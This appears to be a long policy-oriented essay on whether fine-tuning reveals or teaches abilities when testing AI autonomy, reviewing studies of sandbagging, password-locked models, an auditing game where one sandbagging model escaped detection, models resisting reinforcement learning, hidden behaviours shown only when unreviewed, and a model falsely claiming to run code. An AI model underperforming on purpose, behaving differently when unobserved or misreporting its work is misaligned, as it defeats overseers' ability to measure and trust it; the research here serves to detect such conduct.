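GLM-4.5 scored 45.1% on AgencyBench before extra training. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on a different set of 260 runs, its score fell to 29.2%. Training it on 7,610 web-browsing runs instead lowered the score to 36.7%, and training it on 10,000 coding runs raised the score only to 47.8%. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of their fine-tuned model's own successful runs to the training data, the model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, dropped from 15.3% to 8.7%.

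An evaluator who fine-tunes badly can make a capable model look harmless. METR's guidelines suggest guarding against this by trying several versions of the model and using the one that performs best.

The right amount of training also varies. Pan and colleagues saw scores still rising at 491 runs, while Lin and colleagues saw little improvement after about 200. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that success in two simulated worlds often kept improving well beyond ten passes through the training data, and in some settings peaked near the fiftieth. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting example runs that the researchers had set aside. Engineers usually stop training when that happens, but an evaluator who did so here would have stopped too early.

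### The scaffolding can matter as much as the training

Part of the apparent gain from fine-tuning can come from a poor starting point. Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model solved 3.0% of SWE-bench Lite in a general-purpose scaffold that left the model to plan its own work. Fine-tuning raised this to 15.3%. But the same model solved 19.0% without fine-tuning in a scaffold that led it through fixed stages. Fine-tuning it on its own successful runs in that scaffold added only 0.7 percentage points.

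GLM-4.5 is another example. Before fine-tuning, its average on the seven other scores in Xiao and colleagues' comparison was 48.7% without the command-line program and 42.1% with it. Fine-tuning raised the average with the program to only 45.6%. On these tests, the developer could have raised the average more by removing the program than the researchers did by fine-tuning.

Extra attempts can raise a score further. Pan and colleagues had their fine-tuned model try each SWE-bench Verified task 16 times and trained another model to pick the most promising attempt, which took the result from 20.6% to 32.0%. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a later project of the same type, reached 51%, also with selection among attempts, so neither score measures the effect of fine-tuning alone.

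A fair measurement would start with the best prompts and scaffolding the evaluator can find, then fine-tune the model and test it again with the same number of attempts. However, scaffolding and fine-tuning overlap. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on its own runs so that it keeps the benefit of a good scaffold after the scaffold is removed. How well this works depends on the model's size. As a placebo, the researchers also trained an adapter on runs with shuffled answers to check whether the content of the examples mattered.

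### OpenAI's worst-case experiment

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually direct test of the argument from misuse. Before releasing the larger of its two open-weight models, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, mainly through reinforcement learning. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

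In biology, the fine-tuned model did substantially better on many tests. Most of the improvement came from training it to stop refusing and to use a web browser, though it also got somewhat better at biology itself.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning on 264 practice hacking puzzles raised the score on separate, harder puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. Imitating successful runs and selecting better among possible actions did not help much either. The improvement in biology came from fewer refusals and from browsing, but the original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them.

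Wallace and colleagues also noted that the model had already received extensive general agent training. Most of the failures they saw were general agent failures, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. METR's guidelines classify giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious, easily fixed failure. Training on hacking puzzles evidently did not fix it here, which is a reason to test METR's categories by experiment before a law adopts them.

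The fine-tuned model still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, overall. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High", the level at which the company considers a model able to significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

The experiment supports fine-tuning before an open-weight release, because OpenAI could not have known the result without trying. It gives weaker support to the claim that fine-tuning adds little to autonomy in general. OpenAI was testing a model that it wanted to release, and it did not fine-tune for self-improvement, the category in its safety framework closest to independent AI research, because it thought a little further training was unlikely to make a substantial difference. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolding was simple.

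### Models that already act, and models that never learned to

Developers now do much of the agent training themselves. *SWE-RM* (2025) names GLM-4.5, Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax-M1 as models whose training included feedback from running the code they wrote. General agent tuning by an evaluator should usually add less to such a model, because the developer has already taught it to use tools and persist at a task. METR's eight-point gain, OpenAI's cybersecurity results and the 3.6-point gain that Lin and colleagues' larger model got from training on ordinary software runs are all consistent with this.

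A model that has already had agent training can still improve a lot with task-specific fine-tuning. GLM-4.5 had that training and still gained 28 points on AgencyBench. Evaluators can't easily tell whether a particular model will respond like GLM-4.5 or like OpenAI's open-weight model until they try.

The evidence for 2026 models is limited. None of these experiments fine-tuned the strongest closed models of 2026, and many of the tests are small. *String* (2026), for example, reports fine-tuning four recent open-weight models on recorded runs from its own software and testing them on 20 held-out tasks, so each task is worth five points. A model's prior training also makes it harder to tell what new data contributes. *OpenMobile* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate phones, included an older model with little training on screens and menus because it gave a cleaner measure of the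 new data's effect.

Fine-tuning could matter much more for a strong model that its developer never trained to act as an agent. The nearest measured case is GPT-4, whose score rose from 5% to 30% when OpenAI turned it from a text predictor into a product. Strong models without agent training are rare today because customers want agents. They could become more common under Aguirre's proposal, and some would have extensive knowledge and strong reasoning but very little practice using tools. An evaluator who had worked only with today's agents would probably underestimate how much fine-tuning on a few hundred recorded runs could raise the score.

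## Does fine-tuning bring out abilities that a model is hiding?

Fine-tuning is good at recovering a hidden ability if the evaluator has good examples of the kind of task on which the model is holding back. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability and then recovered it by fine-tuning, sometimes with a single example. But fine-tuning also raised the scores of some models that were hiding nothing, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that the model was holding back.

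### Sandbagging and the limits of prompting

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. The term comes from sport, where a player hides their real level to gain an advantage later. In an autonomy test, a sandbagging model might work out how to repair a broken server and then run the wrong command.

A developer could train a model to hide its abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A model with aims of its own might also hide its abilities to avoid restrictions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that something similar can happen by accident, when training meant to remove a dangerous ability only suppresses it. They thought basic monitoring would probably still catch a model of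 the time that was deliberately underperforming. But leading models could already behave differently when tested and imitate the scores of weaker systems.

Better prompts can't rule out sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself, would bring it out. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. An evaluator who has tried a thousand prompts without success still can't be sure that another wouldn't work, so the best score from prompting is only a minimum for what the model can do.

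### Why training should remove it

Redwood Research's case for fine-tuning rests on three claims: that a model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, that it gets a lower reward or matches the examples less well whenever it does so in training, and that training then removes this behaviour on both sets of tasks.

Suppose a model can repair servers but pretends that it can't, and the evaluator fine-tunes it on recorded runs of similar repairs. Because the model can already choose the correct commands, a small change to the weights may be enough to stop it pretending. Redwood Research expects this to take few examples, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule for a model to learn. Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the password experiments, makes a similar argument in a talk, *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (2025). He notes that a model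 trained to refuse harmful requests can resist many prompts, but that fine-tuning on about ten harmful examples undoes the refusals. A model has much less control over how the training algorithm changes its weights than over the words it produces.

Each of the three claims can fail. The first may fail when the evaluator has only a few tasks. In Redwood's example, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on secret cooperation with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the training doesn't address the sandbagging. This risk is greater when the evaluator deliberately makes the two sets very different to avoid teaching the model the test. A model might also recognise that it did not write the recorded runs, and perform well when continuing them but badly when working on its own. Redwood suggests mixing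 human and model writing within each example so that the model can't predict which will come next.

The second claim fails if the examples are worse than what the model could do by itself, because training then rewards the model for imitating weaker work. Even skilled people can produce such examples, since the best method for a person may not be the best for an AI agent. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a careful human could make it slower and less successful. Redwood notes that people can partly compensate with effort, such as by spending a week on an example of work that an agent does in five minutes.

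*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* raises the possibility that future models will reason in idiosyncratic English or without words. Imitation may then become even harder, because nobody could write examples of the model's reasoning for it to copy. An evaluator could use reinforcement learning instead, but the scorer would have to distinguish the model's best work from a deliberately mediocre attempt.

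The third claim is that training removes what it punishes. But a developer may be able to get only a handful of long examples, which may not be enough. If the model sandbags on only one task in a thousand, training barely penalizes it. Redwood also worries about abilities that no training run is long enough to exercise, such as learning on the job over a month. A model might acquire such an ability by extending what it learned on shorter tasks, and engineers would then have no direct way to train the model to show it. This particularly matters for a law on autonomy, because its main purpose is to measure long independent work.

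### Password-locked models

These arguments are hard to check on ordinary models because nobody knows what abilities they are hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a hidden ability of known size. They trained a model to perform well when its prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

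They did this for four realistic tasks. They measured each on problems kept out of the fine-tuning data.

| Task | Locked model (7 billion weights) | Good examples needed | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder | Often one | Close to the level with the password |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek Math | Often one | Close to the level with the password |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek Coder | Few | Well short of the level with the password |
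| Multiple-choice questions | Mistral | A few hundred | Close to the level with the password |

Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because a single-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution. An agent's recorded run is much longer than either, so the first two rows are the better guide to an autonomy test. However, none of the four tasks involved an agent using tools.

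In the third row, the researchers had used reinforcement learning to make the hidden ability better than the written explanations they later used as examples. Imitating those explanations could not fully recover the ability, as Redwood had predicted. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, another weak model, ended up better than Llama but often far below their own level with the password, no matter how many examples they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a real safety evaluation, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude.

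An evaluator testing the most capable model available has no stronger model to copy from, but can instead pay human experts or use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues tried a simple version of reinforcement learning, in which the model generated 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated the process 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model performed so poorly that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

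Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (April 2026) that some models specially trained to resist reinforcement learning could do so. But fine-tuning on harmless example runs quickly recovered the suppressed abilities. A legal test that allowed only reinforcement learning would therefore be less reliable than one that also allowed training on examples.

The password-locked models may have been unusually easy to unlock, because their developers had first trained them to be good at the task and then added a little training to hide it. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models on a toy problem with the password in place from the beginning. These took two to four times as many examples to unlock, which is still not many. Roger is more worried that a future model might invent a hacking technique that appears nowhere in its training data, whereas the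 locked models had seen plenty of good solutions in training. He proposed testing this with a model that is good at mathematics and at Welsh but trained to do badly at mathematics in Welsh. Nobody had run the experiment when he gave his talk.

### Tougher models and a rival method

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with other techniques on password-locked models and on a new type built to be more resistant to elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability of both types. On writing code, which is closer to an agent's work, only fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability of the new type. The researchers conclude that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can. They also found signs that combining techniques works better than using one.

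One technique that failed in their multiple-choice tests was steering, which means changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request, without changing its weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) revisited that result in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They looked for a direction v in the activations that separated honest answers from sandbagged ones. They then replaced the activations h with

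h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

where t\* is the position along v when the model answers honestly. This moves the model to its honest position in that one direction and leaves everything else alone.

In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. In one model examined closely, performance stayed low until the activations had moved about 60% of the way to the honest position, then rose sharply. This helps explain why gentler steering had failed.

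The method could appeal to a court because it gives the model no solutions to copy, so the developer would find it harder to argue that the evaluator had taught the model something. But it needs access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators rarely get. It also needs a sample of the model's honest behaviour for comparison. Le and colleagues had one because they knew how to switch the sandbagging off, but an evaluator might not know how to do that with an unfamiliar model. The method failed on their version of the tougher type of model from *The Elicitation Game*, and its results on code were less consistent. Fine-tuning remains the most widely used approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

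### The auditing game

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, but a legal evaluator would not. Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much this matters. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models were holding back. The red team made both from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained them to imitate a version with 8 billion. One, Cedar, held back on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, held back only on hacking puzzles that required software tools, which made it the closest of the five to a model hiding its autonomy. The remaining three were honest, but the red team had given two of them suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-argument.

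The blue team first spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the activations. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only Cedar was fit for release. Prompting caused much of the error, because some prompts unrelated to the task, including Bible verses, raised the scores of honest models as much as those of the sandbaggers.

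The blue team then had another 80 hours in which it could fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained the model being tested many times over on one successful run by a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, and kept the version that scored highest. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. After the training, Cedar always scored higher than it did with its password.

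Oak escaped detection. The blue team ran out of time to train it on the hacking puzzles, and when training on other tasks did not help, the team lowered its estimated probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one successful hacking run, and its score on the puzzles rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have been enough to expose it.

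Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked on sandbagging models in some earlier studies. The training did not raise either sandbagger's score, and most scores fell. The earlier studies had often used training data closer to the tests. A helpful-only version of a model, which is the kind several developers test, may therefore still sandbag.

### False alarms

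Fine-tuning also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. One honest model gained ten points on difficult science questions after training on a single example, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The small Llama model that the team used as a trusted reference gained ten points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. The blue team ultimately classified only two of the five models correctly.

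Keeping the highest-scoring version probably exaggerated some of these gains, since one version out of many will score well by luck. An evaluator can avoid this by using one set of tasks to choose the version and another to score it. That would not help with noughts and crosses, where the test was too predictable.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, because an evaluator removing it only has to make sure that no model ends up underperforming, while detection also requires not flagging models that aren't sandbagging. They recommend that, for now, developers fine-tune on the kind of task in the test whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

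The researchers caution that their results may not extend far, because both sandbaggers came from the same base model, there was only one blue team, and the tests mostly had clear right answers. So few models can't show how often fine-tuning would succeed in general. A model that sandbags for reasons of its own might resist training in ways a password-locked model does not, such as performing well whenever it recognises training and holding back elsewhere. It might also be easier to catch if it has to reason in writing about when to hold back.

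These experiments are probably better evidence about dishonest developers than about scheming models, since the red team did what a dishonest developer would do. But Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a developer trying to deceive an auditor could go further and build a model that resists fine-tuning. A statute could partly address this by requiring developers to disclose how they trained the model and punishing those who trained it to fail.

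### Known abilities and unexplained gains

The password gave the researchers an independent measure of what the model could do before fine-tuning, which a regulator will not have. On the hacking puzzles, Oak's password raised its score by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35, so the password accounts for only about a third of the gain. The rest might be an ability that the password did not fully release, or a skill that Oak learned from the example. The training puzzle was one of 78, so even if the researchers counted it in the final score, it could explain little more than one point.

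Model A in the invented case gained 38 points, from 20 to 58, and has no password. If hidden ability made up the same share of its gain as of Oak's, about 14 points, it would have scored 34 without the rest, well below the pass mark of 50. There is no reason to expect model A to behave exactly like Oak, but the calculation shows that a regulator could be wrong to treat the whole gain as proof of sandbagging. The password experiments show that fine-tuning can recover an ability known to be there, but not that every ability a model has after fine-tuning was there before.

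How much this matters depends on what the statute restricts. Roger distinguishes elicitation without learning, which only makes the model perform at its best, from elicitation with learning, which may add new abilities. A statute that covers only what the model can already do requires elicitation without learning, and the developer of model A would have a strong argument that 58 includes more than the model could already do. A statute that also covers models someone can "easily" make autonomous, as Aguirre proposes, allows some learning too. Under that wording, an ability that Oak learned from a single example would probably count even if Oak lacked it before.

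Neither kind of statute should make the result depend on proof of sandbagging. The blue team had 240 hours and full access to the weights but misjudged three models out of five. If the law accepted a score after fine-tuning only if the evaluator could prove deception, models like Oak would pass. Proof of deception would still matter in a separate case against a developer accused of rigging the test. A jump in the score should not be enough by itself in such a case, because models that were not sandbagging showed such jumps too.

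A score that stays low after fine-tuning can also be evidence in the developer's favor. If the evaluator trained the model on good examples of the same kind of task and its score barely changed, sandbagging becomes a much less likely explanation. The same score after training on unrelated tasks would be far less reassuring, given Oak's result on that check.

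## When does fine-tuning reveal an ability, and when does it teach one?

Fine-tuning reveals an ability when a model needs very little information from the training examples to perform well, and teaches one when it needs a great deal. Researchers have measured this on short tasks such as arithmetic, and report that teaching an ability takes many times as much information as revealing one. Similar measurements might show whether model A in the invented case already had the ability behind its score of 58 or learned it from the 300 recorded runs.

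These measurements are harder to interpret for long agent tasks. They also depend on what counts as having an ability, which a statute would have to define.

### What it means to have an ability

The simplest account, which can be called the performance account, is that a model has an ability if it performs well when prompted. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes roughly this view, defining capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions. A single failure is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the question may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer.

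The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that most AI researchers use a more generous version, in which a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues, in their work on password-locked models, similarly treated a model as having any ability that a reasonable prompt would bring out.

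Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed without having the ability. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is right, but the model has not added the numbers. A model that has memorised the test answers is a more realistic example.

They therefore propose the trying account, on which a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. "Trying" here means that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task. It does not require a conscious intention. An evaluator can check for trying by changing the question. In an addition problem, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not.

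A third possibility is that having an ability means being able to reach it with few resources. Harding and Sharadin come close to this in a footnote, but they treat success after very little fine-tuning only as indirect evidence that the original model could already do the task. They add that the computing power needed might measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

The three accounts give different answers for two people who take a chess test. One is a strong player who can't read the language of the instructions. The other can read them but has never played chess, though she could learn in a week.

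| Account | Player who can't read the instructions | Beginner who could learn in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | No, unless a translated test counts | No |
| Trying | Yes | No |
| Cost | Yes, for the price of a translation | Only if a week is a small cost |

The beginner would fail today however hard she tried, and most people would say she can learn chess but can't yet play it. A statute about what a model can do now should exclude a model like her. Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform" fits the cost account better, and a model like her might meet it. The developer of model A would compare its model to the beginner, while the evaluator would compare it to the player with the unreadable instructions.

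The trying account works well for a model that refuses a task. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training that makes models refuse mostly changes how often they try and leaves the underlying ability intact. But they recognise that the account has trouble with an imaginary model trained so well to refuse that no prompt could ever make it try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet people would naturally say that it had lost the ability. A developer who deliberately built a passive model would make the same argument. One repair they consider is to say that a model has an ability only if some action it is reasonably likely to take would lead to success.

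The account also has trouble with sandbagging. A password-locked model that imitates a weaker one gives wrong answers that change with the numbers in the question but not with its wording, so it would pass the check for trying. An evaluator could then wrongly conclude that it had done its best. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not show whether a model is trying, and that researchers may have to examine its internal workings.

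An account based on the amount of training avoids both problems, because the evaluator trains the model and records how much training the improvement took. But it needs a unit for that amount and a limit above which the training counts as teaching the ability. The number of examples is an obvious unit, but researchers have also counted trained parameters and bits of information.

### Training a hundred parameters

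The chess player could probably work out what the test required from two solved problems, while the beginner would need far more. One way to look for the same difference in a model is to let training change only a tiny part of it.

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning they could get by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters, or weights. Training 10 to 100 parameters produced up to 50% of the improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands produced 95%. If full fine-tuning raised model A's score from 20 to 58, half the improvement would bring it to 39, and 95% would bring it to about 56.

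A hundred parameters can't store much. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models hold about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 200 bits, or about 25 characters of plain text. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate does not come from fine-tuning experiments. But even if each parameter used all 32 bits of a common number format, the total would be 3,200 bits, or 400 characters. If changing 100 parameters greatly improves a model, the model must already have had most of what it needed.

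A model can pass some tests by learning very little, however. In the auditing game, models copied winning moves at noughts and crosses that would also fit in a few characters. A small change is therefore good evidence of a broad existing ability only if no short trick can pass the test. The results in *Quantifying Elicitation* held across subjects, task formats, model sizes and model families, so a trick is unlikely to explain them all. A better score on unfamiliar kinds of task would be further evidence.

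The researchers found that an S-shaped curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. They describe this relationship as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching. However, the curve has a steep part but no sharp break, so it does not provide a natural legal limit on the number of trained parameters.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same set of only 29 pieces of written reasoning by DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered a substantial part of the reasoning performance the researchers were looking for, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse.

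This resembles the comparison between models A and B and leaves a similar doubt, because larger models may learn faster. The researchers partly addressed this by training the large model with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, in which matrix B has one column and matrix A has one row. The model still improved substantially with only 0.03% as many trainable parameters, so greater room to store new material can't be the whole explanation. But the large model may still have learned more from each example, so the researchers claim only that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

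### Counting what the model takes from its examples

A second approach measures how much useful information the model takes from the data, and lets the evaluator train as many parameters as needed. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure based on the model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

Here the loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A loss of four bits means that the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1/16, and a loss of one bit means a probability of 1/2. The evaluator records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it for the first time. After all the training, the evaluator measures the average loss on held-out examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

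EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it and L is the final test loss.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice has the training questions and answers, but Bob has only the questions. She sends him the answers one at a time, compressed using the model's predictions, and both of them train their copies after each one. The higher the probability the model gives an answer, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. Some of the bits encode details that even the finished model can't predict. Subtracting those leaves the information that made the model better at new examples.

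Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, starting with a loss of 4 bits and ending with a test loss of 1 bit. The quick model's losses are 4, then 1.5, then 1 for the other 98 examples, so its EDL is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 bits. The slow model's loss falls by 0.03 after every example, from 4 on the first to 1.03 on the last, so its EDL is 3 + 2.97 + 2.94 + … + 0.03 = 151.5 bits.

Both models end with the same test loss, so an evaluator who measured them only before and after training would see no difference between them. The quick model needed hardly any information from the examples, which suggests that it already had most of the ability. The slow model needed over 40 times as much information.

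Donoway and colleagues also associate elicitation with an EDL per example that falls steadily as the training set grows, and teaching with one that may rise at first. The two invented models show both patterns.

| Examples used for training | Quick model: bits per example | Slow model: bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.165 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 1.515 |

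A low total can be misleading if training stops early. After ten examples the slow model's total is 1.65 bits, less than the quick model's 3.5, because it has learned so little that its loss has fallen by just 0.3 bits, compared with three for the quick model. An evaluator therefore has to compare the information a model absorbed with how much it improved.

One example can have a large effect because it may show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could have the answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can add still has to guess which kind of answer the user wants. If eight kinds were equally likely, an example that ruled out seven would resolve three bits of uncertainty.

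Teaching takes longer when a task has many separate parts. Suppose repairing servers involves 20 equally common faults, and the model has to see an example of each fault before it can fix it. If the evaluator picks examples at random, the model will need about 72 on average to see all 20 faults. Donoway and colleagues use a simplified model of this kind to explain why further examples can become more valuable as the training set gets closer to covering every part of the task.

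EDL is useful partly because it excludes training that doesn't improve the model's answers to new questions. A model trained on random answers could memorise them without getting better at new questions, so its EDL should be close to zero however long it trained. A measure based on computing power would count the same training as a large amount of teaching. EDL is also easy to calculate, because the evaluator needs only the losses from the first pass through the data and the final test loss.

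### Experiments with a known starting point

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to models of several families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information than elicitation to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance.

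A comparison like this needs an independent way to know which abilities the models already had. Donoway and colleagues describe a companion experiment that provided one by teaching models a skill in advance. For example, a model might learn multiplication and then train on a task that requires it. Teaching the skill first reduced the information needed for the later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation.

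This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, because the researchers knew what they had added. The companion experiments used models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Those models were far smaller than the ones a statute would probably restrict.

The experiment also shows how an evaluator could accidentally get the wrong answer. If the evaluator gave model A general agent tuning first and started counting bits only when task-specific fine-tuning began, anything the general tuning taught would look like an ability the model already had. If the law applies to the model as delivered, the count has to start from the delivered weights.

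The size of the adapter matters too. In the companion experiments, small adapters did worse than full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than a certain amount of information per trained parameter. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than one bit for teaching. The 65,536-parameter adapter in the earlier LoRA example would reach the elicitation limit somewhere between about 650 and 6,500 bits. Donoway and colleagues say the reason for these limits is still an open question, so an evaluator who uses a very small adapter to save money should check that a larger one does not score much higher.

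### Too much training can hide the difference

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. They built five models that behaved badly when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their replies. One left out obvious safety warnings, for example, and another praised faulty reasoning. For each, they also built a control that behaved well whatever its instructions.

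Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models with hidden behaviours from their controls. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, including the controls, on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, changing only a random fraction of the parameters. When they trained 5% of the parameters, each model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. For most behaviours, the difference was greatest when they trained between 3% and 10%.

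Training too few parameters taught the models nothing. Training too many closed the gap, because the controls learned the behaviour as well.

Kane and colleagues found the same thing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that nobody had altered for the experiment. It sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that caused this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model separately on examples of each behaviour, using 5% of an adapter's parameters. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter for the false claims about code, but no effect for anger or hard drugs.

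The training examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. The researchers also tested seven models that another team had trained to hide a behaviour and not confess to it. Training on 200 examples of related behaviour separated all seven from the original model, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters. In one case the hidden behaviour was scepticism about certain AI laws, and the training examples argued for releasing advanced AI quickly and dismissed internal safety checks.

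The study examined how strongly models tended towards behaviours they could presumably all produce, such as writing an angry reply. A model that lacks the ability to repair a server, however, may still fail after the evaluator trains every parameter. Kane and colleagues also did not establish how often their method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. One of the five behaviours, leaving a job unfinished, was hard to bring out even in the model built to have it.

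If the result does carry over to abilities, evaluators face a trade-off. Training the whole model should give the best estimate of the highest score it can reach, but it could erase the evidence of which abilities the model had before fine-tuning. An evaluator who needs both could train only a few parameters in one copy of the model, and as many as are needed to reach the highest score in another.

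### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether this adds reasoning ability or selects methods that the model could already use occasionally before this training. The disagreement matters for an autonomy test because the developer can argue that the model learned the task during the evaluator's training, even if that training included no worked examples and so never showed the model how to do it.

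The case for selection is that this training can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces. In the set-up that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model tries each problem several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the formula for a common version, known as GRPO. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight given to an attempt with reward r is

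A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, the training gives it a weight of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts about 57% of the time, but a model with a 0.1% chance will do so less than 1% of the time. The training therefore depends on the model already succeeding sometimes. Greenblatt and colleagues encountered this limit in mathematics.

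*Scale-Dependent Elicitation* gives some indirect support to the view that fine-tuning reveals existing abilities. If 29 written examples can recover much of a large model's reasoning performance, expensive reinforcement learning may also draw on abilities the model already had. But the researchers trained on another model's reasoning, so the result does not show what reinforcement learning itself adds.

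Researchers who think fine-tuning can teach an ability point to new behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 rewarded it for correct answers in the right format and did not grade its reasoning. The model still developed habits of checking and reflecting on its work, and it did better on complex problems than similar models trained only on examples. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning added an ability, because the base model was presumably trained on a great deal of text in which people check their work, and it may sometimes have checked its own before it was rewarded.

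Long tasks give a better argument that fine-tuning can add an ability, because improvements on each step compound. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It can already do every step, but it will finish the whole task only about 0.1% of the time. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will finish about 35% of the time.

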